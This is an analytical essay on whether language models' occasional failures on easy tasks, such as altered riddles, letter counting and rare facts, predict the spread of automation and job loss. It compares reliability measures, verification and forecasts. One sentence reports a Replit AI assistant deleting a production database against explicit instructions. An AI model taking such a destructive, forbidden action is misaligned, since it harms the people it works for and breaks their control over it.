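# Whether rare-case failures on easy tasks predict how far AI automation will spread

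## What rare-case failures are and what a forecast must infer from them

A rare-case failure is an error that an AI system makes on a task most people find easy, but only on a few inputs or in a few attempts. Forecasters disagree about whether such errors are evidence of how much human work AI will take over. The systems discussed here are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in response to text or pictures.

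Two results from November 2026 show why the question comes up. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues 2026), published the same month, is a test of elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

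The contrast is a little unfair. A model needs to produce only one correct proof, and a checking program can discard every draft that fails. But it has to answer the mug question correctly every time someone asks, with no program to check the answer.

### Why models learn common things better than rare ones

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions of them, in large models) that turn an input into an output. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets most of these parameters. The training software gives the model passages of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Later stages shape how the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

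*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains what this procedure does to rare facts. A fact's average effect on the parameters is proportional to how often it appears in the training text. A rare fact changes the parameters only occasionally, and updates from other text can overwrite its effect in between. The model can also lower its average error by guessing what is typical. For an obscure person from eighteenth-century France, it can predict "peasant", since that fits most such people, but if the person was not a peasant, the result is a fluent, false sentence.

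Models also have limited room to store facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that they store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an organisation's founding year takes about nine bits, because knowing that it lies between 1500 and 2025 still leaves some 500 possible years. At those rates, a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million founding years, even if they stored nothing else.

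Zipf's law describes how often common and rare words appear in text. A word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) calls this a remarkably good approximation for many collections of text, though *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) warns that it is only a rough regularity. The frequency of facts plausibly follows a similar curve, known as a power law. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) contrasts the colour of the sky, which writers mention constantly, with the house number of one John Doe. One explanation it lists is a rich-get-richer effect, in which topics people already discuss attract more discussion.

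Suppose that a body of text mentions a million different facts, 100 million times in all, and follows Zipf's law exactly. The arithmetic then gives:

| Rank of the fact | Times the text mentions it | Share of all mentions that go to facts up to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,950,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 695,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 6,950 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 69 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 100% |

A model that had learned only the 1,000 most common facts would know 0.1 percent of the million facts, but those would account for about half of all mentions. The other 999,000 facts form a long tail. Each is rare, but together they account for 48 percent of mentions. Real training text is messier than this, and most developers do not publish theirs, so researchers usually use a proxy to estimate pretraining frequency (how often a fact, entity or pattern occurs in that text). Frequency in text also differs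 from frequency at work. For example, a clerk may handle a form every morning that hardly anyone writes about online.

### Three kinds of failure

The phrase "rare-case failure" covers errors with quite different causes.

A rare-fact failure is a wrong answer about something that the training data seldom mention. The founding year of a small organisation is a clear example, because nobody can work it out from other facts; a model has either stored it or not. Most people don't know the year either, but they find the task easy because they can look it up, as can a model with a search tool. Badhe and colleagues distinguish several kinds of rare material: languages with little written text, cultures with little presence online, specialist knowledge such as the procedural rules of lower courts, and events too recent or too old for the training text to cover well.

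An unusual-variant failure is a wrong answer to a familiar kind of problem after a small change in its wording, objects or layout. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that plain counting gives the answer, and altered 29 other riddles in a similar way. Nine models answered both versions of each riddle ten times. They got 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, and nine out of ten errors on the altered ones were trick answers to questions that had no trick. The models ran without extended reasoning, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the results still show what the failure looks like.

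An intermittent failure occurs when a model answers a question wrongly on some attempts and correctly on others. This can happen because the model computes probabilities for the next token and the software usually draws from them at random, so two runs may diverge early. For example, a customer-service agent might approve a refund on one run and deny the identical request on the next.

Evidence about one of these kinds of failure may not hold for another, and seeing something more often in training can even have opposite effects on different kinds. Rare-fact failures happen because the model has seen something too seldom, whereas many of the riddle errors look like the result of having seen something too often. Fascendini and colleagues tested how well each model could recite the original riddles from memory and found that stronger memorisation went with higher odds of solving a riddle (multiplied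 by 1.43) but lower odds of solving its altered version (multiplied by 0.76). More training text might therefore fix rare-fact failures without helping the model with variants. Taking a vote over several attempts can repair an intermittent failure, but if a model never stored a founding year, every attempt will be a guess.

### Easy for whom, and how often

Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. Unlike the models, the 100 people who took the riddle test did better on the altered riddles (80.5 percent right) than on the genuine ones (50.5 percent). Kelly and colleagues found a similar reversal across types of question, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. This matters for item-response models, statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty together, because the simplest of them assume that the order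 of difficulty is the same for everybody.

"Easy" is also sometimes just the test-writer's opinion. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 questions designed to be trivial for people, but it had no human control group. On every run, eight models all answered the same ten questions correctly and all failed the same three. Some of the failures came from the same category as some of the successes, so knowing a question's category would not have been enough to predict the result.

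Average success rates also don't separate capability from reliability. Capability is whether a model can do a task at all, and reliability is how consistently it does the task across attempts and close variants. Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Two hypothetical models could each be right 90 percent of the time on the same 100 tasks. Model A always succeeds on 90 of the tasks and always fails on the other ten. Model B has a random 10 percent chance of failing on each attempt at any task.

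| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The last row uses a consistency measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on each task. A model scores 1 if it always gets the same result on a given task, even if that result is failure, and 0 if it succeeds on half its attempts at every task. Model B is more capable than model A but less reliable. An employer who knows which ten tasks model A fails can give those to a person and leave the rest to the model, while model B needs a check, or repeated attempts, on every task. The paper treats consistency as only one part of reliability, along with robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether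 the model's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are).

### From a wrong answer to a forecast

Someone who sees a model miscount coffee mugs and concludes that people will keep their jobs has made four inferences, usually without listing them:

1. A model that fails on the test will fail in a similar way at work.
2. Later models will go on failing.
3. Dealing with the failure takes a person.
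4. The need for a person preserves employment.

Each can break while the others hold.

Test failures may not carry over to work because researchers often choose questions that models are known to fail. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had got wrong, which is useful for studying errors but not for estimating how common they are. They also withheld search and code, which an employer would probably supply. Success on tests may not carry over either. Rabanser and colleagues point to an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

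It is hard to judge whether a type of failure persists, because a developer can fix a model's answer to one question without fixing the type of failure behind it. If next year's models all count the mugs correctly, they may see better, or the mug question may have entered their training data. A forecaster needs to know which, and new questions of the same type are better evidence than the old ones.

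Whether a failure requires a person depends on what else could catch it. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof for errors, because several independent programs checked it. Experts did have to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis and not something weaker, and they had vetted that statement beforehand. Few jobs have a checker as good as Lean. But an employer may also have the model look things up, compare several attempts, reorganize the work so that the difficult case never arises, or accept the errors.

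The inference about employment is the one people most often leave unstated, and it conflates automation potential with labour displacement. Automation potential is the share of tasks that an AI system can complete to an acceptable standard without human edits. Labour displacement is a fall in the amount of human labour employed because machines do the work, so it also depends on adoption. An office with 100 clerks might adopt a model that handles 95 percent of claims correctly. If nobody can tell which claims the model got wrong, clerks must check them all. If checking a claim takes a quarter as long as handling it from scratch, the office needs 25 clerks to check and five to redo the failures. That is 70 fewer clerks, even though a person still checks every claim. If cheaper processing then tripled the number of claims, the office would need 90 clerks.

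AI research illustrates the difference between automation potential and employment. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75 percent of a set of complex coding tasks. These figures bear on automation potential but don't measure how many researchers are employed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. By the company's own account, the agents have so far changed its researchers' daily work and increased their output, which is compatible with hiring more researchers or fewer.

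A forecaster who gives each of the four inferences an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. If any of them is wrong, rare-case failures are no longer a reason to expect the jobs to stay, though the jobs might still survive for reasons unrelated to errors, such as customers preferring to deal with a person.

There are three views on how much of this chain of inference holds. The first is that rare-case failures limit how much work AI can take over. The second is that these failures shrink as models improve, or that employers can work around them. The third is that they are the wrong thing to measure, and that forecasters should test AI systems directly on paid work.

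## The case that rare-case failures limit automation

The view that rare-case failures limit automation rests on the claims that these failures will persist and that even a few are enough to matter. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, a blog post from about 2024, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, fail in unusual situations because of the way they learn. *Value of the Long Tail*, an essay from around 2020 on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a small share of failures can remove most of the value of automating a task, because a person has to stay to deal with them.

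### Why networks might always fail on outliers

Marcus calls current machine learning "lousy at outliers", meaning inputs unlike the examples a system trained on. Training adjusts a network to fit its examples, and the network's response to a new input then depends on which examples the input resembles. This works well for inputs close to the examples but breaks down for inputs further away. Marcus first saw the pattern in experiments on small three-layer networks, which generalised a little but made "boneheaded" errors on very simple problems when the inputs were far enough from the training examples. He published an explanation in 1998, attributing the errors to the "localism" of how networks learn, and he thinks it applies equally to today's much larger networks.

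His main example is a car crash that Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed in a Wall Street Journal video about accidents involving driverless cars. A double trailer had overturned on the road, and the car's software failed to recognise it because it had not trained on pictures of one lying that way. Koopman said a person would have seen that "something big is in the middle of the road". The developer could add pictures of overturned trailers to the training data, but the next obstacle might be a fallen crane.

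Marcus thinks people avoid this problem because they also use abstract rules. His example is the English past tense, which he and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied in the early 1990s. Some verbs are irregular (sing and sang, go and went), while others add "-ed". Enthusiasts for neural networks wanted one network to learn all of them by similarity. Marcus and Pinker argued that the brain has two systems, using similarity for irregular verbs and a rule for regular ones. The rule works even on a verb that nobody has used before, as in Pinker's example of Yeltsin having "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. A system that relied only on similarity might form the past tense of the new verb "to bling" by copying "sing" and produce "blang".

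Marcus wants a car to have a rule of this kind too, telling it not to run into big things, whatever they are and whichever way up they lie. He makes the same point about multiplication. No training set can cover every problem with large numbers, so language models often get them wrong, while a calculator follows a procedure that works for any numbers. He proposes a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system (a program that applies explicit rules). Until something like it exists, he argues, nobody should think that AI with general human abilities is close, because there is "no general solution to the outlier problem".

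This argument fits unusual-variant failures best. The models that gave trick answers to riddles with no trick in them were doing roughly what Marcus describes, copying the answer to a similar question. The argument fits the other two kinds of failure less well. A model can't use a rule to work out a founding year it never stored. And if a model answers a question correctly on half its attempts, the question can't be entirely beyond what it learned.

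The post's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion. Results from three-layer networks may not hold for models with billions of parameters, and one crash can't show whether better training would have prevented it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that generative AI will fail if a problem is "far enough from the space of trained examples", since no training text contained such a proof. A defender of Marcus could reply that the model worked with Lean, a symbolic system. That is a fair point about neural networks, but it doesn't help much with forecasting jobs, because an employer who can buy the combination has no reason to care which part handles the outliers.

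### What a car that works 99 percent of the time is worth

*Value of the Long Tail* is about how much value is lost to failures, whatever their cause. Its first example is a car that drives itself safely on 99 trips out of 100 but needs a human driver to step in on the other trip to prevent an accident. The author guesses that such a car would generate less than 10 percent of the economic value of one that never needs help, and maybe less than 1 percent. Most of the value of a self-driving car would come from giving American workers back the hour or so they spend commuting each weekday, and a driver who must be ready to take over doesn't get that time back.

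These percentages are guesses, but the loss could be this large, and most of it comes from not knowing when the failures will happen. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year would need to intervene on about five of them. If the car could identify those trips in advance, the commuter could read a book on the other 495 and get 99 percent of the benefit. Because it can't, the commuter has to watch the road on all 500.

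The mortgage startup ran into a similar problem. Its staff thought they could automate at least 90 percent of the conditions for approving a loan, weighted by how often each one came up, and they were roughly right. But the large majority of loans had something odd about them, such as income from alimony or a side job, an ex-spouse on the title, a half-repaired roof, or a government subsidy that needed extra paperwork. No single oddity was very common. Once a person had to look at the file, the company could no longer offer an instant decision, and automation lost most of its value.

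There are two fairly obvious ways round this. A company can turn the odd cases away, as a lender might by accepting only salaried applicants with simple finances. Or it can have one person oversee many cases at once and step in where necessary. The essay gives two reasons why shared oversight may not work:

- **Reaction time.** A car about to crash can't wait for someone in a control room to look up, and an applicant who has been promised an instant answer won't wait either.
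- **Context.** In some mortgages the requirements depend on one another. A borrower may need document A or B, but B may count only if the file also contains E. A person then has to understand the whole application to settle any part of it, and that understanding is most of the work.

The value of automation therefore lies in handling rare cases if a company can't avoid them and one person can't cover several of them. A commenter on the essay added that operators who seldom take over may lack the practice to do it well.

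Plenty of office work doesn't meet these conditions. A refund request can usually wait until the afternoon, and a clerk can often understand it in a minute. Watching a car takes as long as driving it, so supervision saves the driver no time, but in the earlier example of the claims office, checking was quick enough for 30 clerks to replace 100. The argument is strong for driving and instant mortgages, and it gets weaker as checking takes less time.

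### How rare oddities add up

Most of the startup's loans still need a person, even though the software handles 90 percent of the conditions, because each loan has many conditions and any of them could be unusual.

Suppose that there are 20 possible oddities, each present in 5 percent of applications, and that they occur independently of one another. The chance that an application has none of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance that it has at least one is

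1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So 64 percent of applications need a person, although each oddity is rare and the average application has only one.

If the company now automates the oddities one at a time, 40 percent of applications still need a person after the first ten, and 23 percent after 15. Automating the first oddity raises the share of trouble-free applications by about two percentage points, and automating the last raises it by five. The early gains are the smallest, which is one reason a company might give up halfway.

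The figure of 64 percent depends heavily on assuming that oddities are independent, but real ones tend to occur together. Someone who receives alimony, for example, is more likely than other applicants to have an ex-spouse on the title. Suppose a fifth of applicants have complicated lives and a 21 percent chance of each oddity, while the rest have a 1 percent chance of each. Every oddity still occurs in 5 percent of applications overall. At least one oddity would then appear in 99 percent of the complicated applications and 18 percent of the simple ones, which comes to 34 percent of the total.

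| How the 20 oddities occur, each in 5% of applications | Applications with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same application | 100% |
| Independently | 64% |
| Mostly among a complicated fifth of applicants | 34% |
| Always all together | 5% |

A forecaster who knows only how common each oddity is can't tell whether the company needs a person for every application or for one in 20. Similarly, testers can't use an AI model's error rates on separate skills to tell how many whole jobs it can finish, unless they also record which errors occur together.

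A follow-up essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, makes the stronger claim that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". One reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that engineers might still build a superhuman driver by fixing problems one at a time. According to this reader, when a car is safe on 99 percent of trips, its failures look like software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one, not like six subsystems going wrong independently. The reader seems to be right, since fixing problems one at a time does work in the mortgage example, though slowly at first. And if many failures have a common cause, such as poor vision, one improvement could remove many of them at once.

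### Beating people and still losing money

A machine might make fewer mistakes than people and still be a bad purchase. Brundage (2015), then a researcher at Arizona State University, warned in *Modeling Progress in AI* that a system might outperform people in almost all cases but fail catastrophically in the rest, "in a way that humans never would". A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would not use such a system. Brundage concluded that worst-case performance may matter more in business than in research, and that forecasters need measures of it as well as of average performance.

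A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still cost more to use if its mistakes are expensive enough. In an invented example, a person handles a claim for $12 and makes a $100 mistake on one claim in 100, which adds an average of $1 per claim. A machine handles a claim for $2 and makes mistakes a hundredth as often, on one claim in 10,000, but each mistake costs $200,000, which adds an average of $20 per claim. The total is $13 per claim for the person and $22 for the machine.

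If the developer then halves the machine's error rate, its cost falls to $12 per claim and it becomes the cheaper option. A limit like this can hold for years and then end after a fairly modest improvement. The same is true of the car, where most of the value comes only when the driver can stop watching. Rare-case failures may therefore explain why a job has survived so far but help little in predicting how gradually it will disappear.

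### A permanent limit or a long delay

People often fail to distinguish two claims about rare-case failures. The strong claim is that neural networks trained with current methods will never be reliable in unusual cases. The weak claim is that AI will take a long time to become reliable in those cases, whether through better networks or some new method.

Marcus makes the strong claim in his post on outliers, where he calls the problem "inherent" in how networks learn. In his 2026 writing about jobs, he mostly makes the weak claim. *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)* (2026) argues that AI can seldom replace a whole worker, because it may be able to do only part of a job and makes silly mistakes that are sometimes hard to detect. He adds that this will probably change someday, most likely after radical advances that "could be a decade or more away".

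He had gone further in a Business Insider interview that February, *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026), saying AI would likely "replace most human labor over the next century", though not in the next year or two. By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he conceded that reliability may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors are putting in. So the best-known defender of the outlier argument thinks that outliers limit what present methods can do and that better methods are some way off, but he doesn't think outliers will protect most jobs for good.

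Marcus's favourite evidence from business is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 Klarna, which had stopped hiring, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. By spring 2025 the company was recruiting again. Marcus calls this the "Klarna effect" and expects other companies to repeat it. But he doesn't say how many people Klarna took on, so the assistant may still have been doing most of the work. It is also unclear whether Klarna resumed hiring because of rare errors or because the assistant's service was generally mediocre.

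The strong claim predicts that each new model will do clearly worse on freshly altered versions of easy problems than on the familiar versions. If several generations of models closed that gap on questions written after their training, without help from a calculator, code or a proof checker, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The test excludes these tools because Marcus recommends hybrids, which combine neural networks with tools of this kind. If a hybrid closed the gap, he would be right about neural networks, but anyone who had used his argument to predict that people would keep their jobs would still be wrong.

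The weak claim can't be tested without a date, and the date should be later for jobs that tolerate fewer errors, so driving would be automated long after email sorting. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold cut in errors takes two years and that a system starts at 90 percent accuracy. It would be ready in two years for a job that tolerates one error in 100, and in eight years for a job that tolerates one in 100,000.

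In August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus doubts this in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars. He also cites ten challenges that he raised at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2015 warning. By Marcus's count in September 2026, AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. However, ordinary people can do only some of the ten. Marcus includes writing a prize-winning novel as an example of what the smartest people can do, and whether AI can do that has little to do with whether it makes mistakes on easy tasks.

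Other people expect a delay for reasons that don't depend on rare errors. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. A sharp fall in employment across many occupations soon after some laboratory result would be evidence against his view. Slow change over the next decade would fit both his view and Marcus's, so it wouldn't show that errors had caused the delay. Comparing jobs would be more informative. If errors hold automation back, it should spread fastest where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and most slowly where a single bad mistake is ruinous.

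## The case that rare-case failures shrink or can be worked around

People who expect fast automation can admit that today's models make silly mistakes and still think, for three reasons, that these mistakes are weak evidence about future jobs. First, famous mistakes have often disappeared within a model generation or two. Second, occasional mistakes didn't stop models from solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Third, employers use models within larger systems that can catch some of the models' errors.

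### What became of the famous mistakes

In a well-known mistake from 2024, most models said the letter r occurs twice in "strawberry" instead of three times, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The primer attributes the mistake to tokenization, because the model receives a number standing for the word instead of its letters. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the example, reports similar trouble with questions about 500 randomly chosen words.

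Users soon found that a model could answer correctly if they asked it to list the letters before counting them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, answered correctly without that instruction, though it took about 22 seconds. By January 2026, the most advanced models could answer the question directly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026).

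Sceptics reply that developers just patch the cases that become famous. They are probably at least partly right here. The same paper presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, and in November 2025 the models still got slight variations wrong. Adding an extra r to "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis was enough to get a wrong answer from Gemini. The paper shows only a selection from a few attempts to trip the models up, so we can't tell from it how common such errors were, but they weren't hard to find.

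Patching can't fully explain the improvement, though. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, had models count how often a single character occurred in whole paragraphs, for which developers couldn't have supplied the answers in advance. OpenAI's o1 counted correctly at least once in five tries for every paragraph, while none of the other six models did so for more than 30 percent of them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 could count lists of up to 317 items with only a few isolated errors.

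Beyond 317, the same model's accuracy collapsed within a narrow range. Another leading model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). So the failure now starts at much higher counts, but small changes in layout can still bring it back at lower ones. It also persists in cheaper models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on counting letters and found their accuracy close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

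Altered riddles have a similar history. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour. Changing the number of purple chameleons to 15 makes this easy, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

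Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 17.5 percent of the trivial versions correctly, and OpenAI's newer o3 answered 74.2 percent. Every model tested on reworded versions did better on those. When football fans replaced the chameleons, for example, the text no longer resembled the famous puzzle, and models were less likely to repeat its solution.

The riddle test from June 2026, which used different questions and no extended reasoning, shows how uneven the progress has been. On the altered riddles, Fascendini and colleagues measured these accuracies:

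| Developer | Model | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 47% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 44% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |

Google's newer model almost solved the problem, while OpenAI's made no progress and Anthropic's larger, newer model did worse than its small one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43 percent of the original riddles almost word for word, but Gemini looked for a trick in only 3 percent of its answers to the altered versions, compared with 78 percent for Opus. A model that has memorized a riddle can evidently still recognize an altered version. Google may have trained Gemini on altered puzzles, since Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had published theirs the year before. Even if it did,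 the training addressed a type of failure and worked on new examples.

Kelly and colleagues provide better evidence on the patching theory. They collected errors that had spread on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt, even though the test was built around questions that at least one model had got wrong. If developers had fixed only the publicised cases, these scores should have been much lower. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which suggests that the remaining errors are concentrated in a type of task that has improved less.

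So the record suggests that most of today's embarrassing examples will soon be out of date. It is weaker evidence about obscure failures, because nobody keeps a list of them and developers have less reason to fix them.

### Why slips did not reveal the limit of ability

The second argument is that a model's occasional errors on easy questions don't show how hard a problem it can solve. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 people often complained that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 models won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, the same month that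 Kelly and colleagues reported leading models making mistakes on elementary questions.

A forecaster might have thought this combination impossible. Suppose that a model gets each step of an argument right 98 percent of the time and that a proof needs 1,000 steps. If one bad step ruins the proof and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through is

0.98^1000 ≈ 0.0000000017,

or about one in 600 million. Malek and colleagues saw errors build up in this way on logic problems. They gave models a formula and asked which of four options made it true. OpenAI's o1 was right every time on the shallowest formulas but only 35 percent of the time on the deepest ones, where guessing would have scored 25 percent.

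If a program checks every step as the model produces it, the model has to repeat only the steps that fail, so an error that would have ruined an unchecked proof leads only to another attempt. At 98 percent accuracy per step, 1,000 correct steps take about 1,020 attempts on average.

In simplified terms, Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, so finding a proof still takes real ability. The Riemann proof therefore shows that a model can have this ability and still make silly mistakes, but not that those mistakes are harmless in work that nobody checks.

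Automatic checking also helps during training. A developer can give a model huge numbers of problems, have a program mark the answers, and adjust the model to favour what worked. This is far slower and more expensive when a person has to judge every answer. Models should therefore improve fastest in work such as proof and well-specified programming, where the remaining errors are also easiest for a system to catch.

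Programs can't check the results of most work. No program can confirm that a refund was fair or that a film editor cut a scene at the right moment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", and that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. Cindy Wu, a critic, argues that most of the difficulty is in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that better AI would then improve at everything else.

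That reply may be right, but it makes the argument depend on another forecast. For an employer with no easy way to check the work, the mathematical results are a good reason not to assume that a task is too hard for AI, but they are weak evidence that AI will do it correctly every time.

### Making a system more reliable than its model

The third argument is that employers can work around the failures even if the model doesn't improve. They can give it a calculator or a search tool, have it attempt a task several times, use a second model to check its work, or send the difficult cases to a person.

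Tools are the simplest workaround. A single line of code can count the letters in any word correctly, and looking things up can fix many failures on rare facts. Having the model reason for longer is less dependable. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found that turning on written reasoning in 77 models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far they could count was zero. Tools also have limits. They help only if the system uses them at the right moment, and a calculator can't do tasks such as finding the coffee mugs in a photograph.

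Repeated attempts help a lot if errors are independent, so that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success, and if something can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The earlier models A and B, both right 90 percent of the time, show the difference these conditions make.

| Method | Errors fall at random (model B) | The same tasks always fail (model A) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
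| Three attempts, pick one blindly | 90% | 90% |
| Three attempts, majority vote | 97.2% | 90% |
| Three attempts, a perfect checker picks | 99.9% | 90% |

If errors are random and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, a system with a perfect checker fails only when all three attempts fail, a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A majority vote is a weaker way to detect errors, because it relies on right answers agreeing with one another more often than wrong ones do. If the same tasks always fail, the checker is still useful because it shows which ones to give to a person.

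Voting can even lower accuracy when a model keeps making the same mistake, such as looking for tricks in the altered riddles. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 30 percent chance of answering each altered riddle correctly and gave the same trick answer whenever it was wrong, the majority of three attempts would be right only 22 percent of the time.

The five best models tested by Kelly and colleagues scored 100 percent when one correct answer in a family of four related questions was enough, but averaged 85.8 percent when all four had to be correct. An employer can't get the higher figure without a way to recognise the correct answer.

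A second model can do the checking if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a checker flags 80 of those along with 5 percent of the right ones, a person reviews 125 answers and 20 errors get through instead of 100. If the checker makes most of the same mistakes as the first model and flags only 20 of the wrong answers, 80 errors get through. Buying the checker from a different company may not prevent this overlap, because models from several companies got the same riddles wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been a good checker for that test, unlike most of the other models.

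Where a perfect checker exists, an employer can also choose how many attempts to buy before handing a case to a person. Suppose an attempt costs $1, a person costs $20 per case, and the model succeeds on 90 percent of attempts. If errors are random, allowing one attempt costs an average of $3 per case, and allowing up to three costs $1.13. If the same cases always fail, the extra attempts are wasted and the average with up to three attempts is $3.20, still far below the $20 for having a person do every case.

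Retrying answers part of the case from *Value of the Long Tail*. A self-driving car can't try the same junction three times, but a system that drafts contracts can try again before anyone relies on the result, as long as a person or another system recognises the bad draft. Engineering helps most with intermittent failures, because they are the most likely to be independent, and least with unusual variants of a task that every available model gets wrong in the same way.

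### Do the forecasters count these failures?

Rare-case failures play hardly any direct role in the main forecasts from November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

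The forecasters' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration, which the forecasters translate into a speed-up of 1.7 times. They also extrapolate how much faster staff say they work with AI, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and how well AI judges which experiments to run. These methods, none of which uses error rates on easy questions, give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

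The group's earlier method took somewhat more account of reliability. It used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level such as 50 or 80 percent. Even the 80 percent level allows one failure in five, so it can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in 10,000. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough to automate coding. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. That measure includes rare-case failures indirectly, since time spent repairing a model's mistakes reduces the speed-up.

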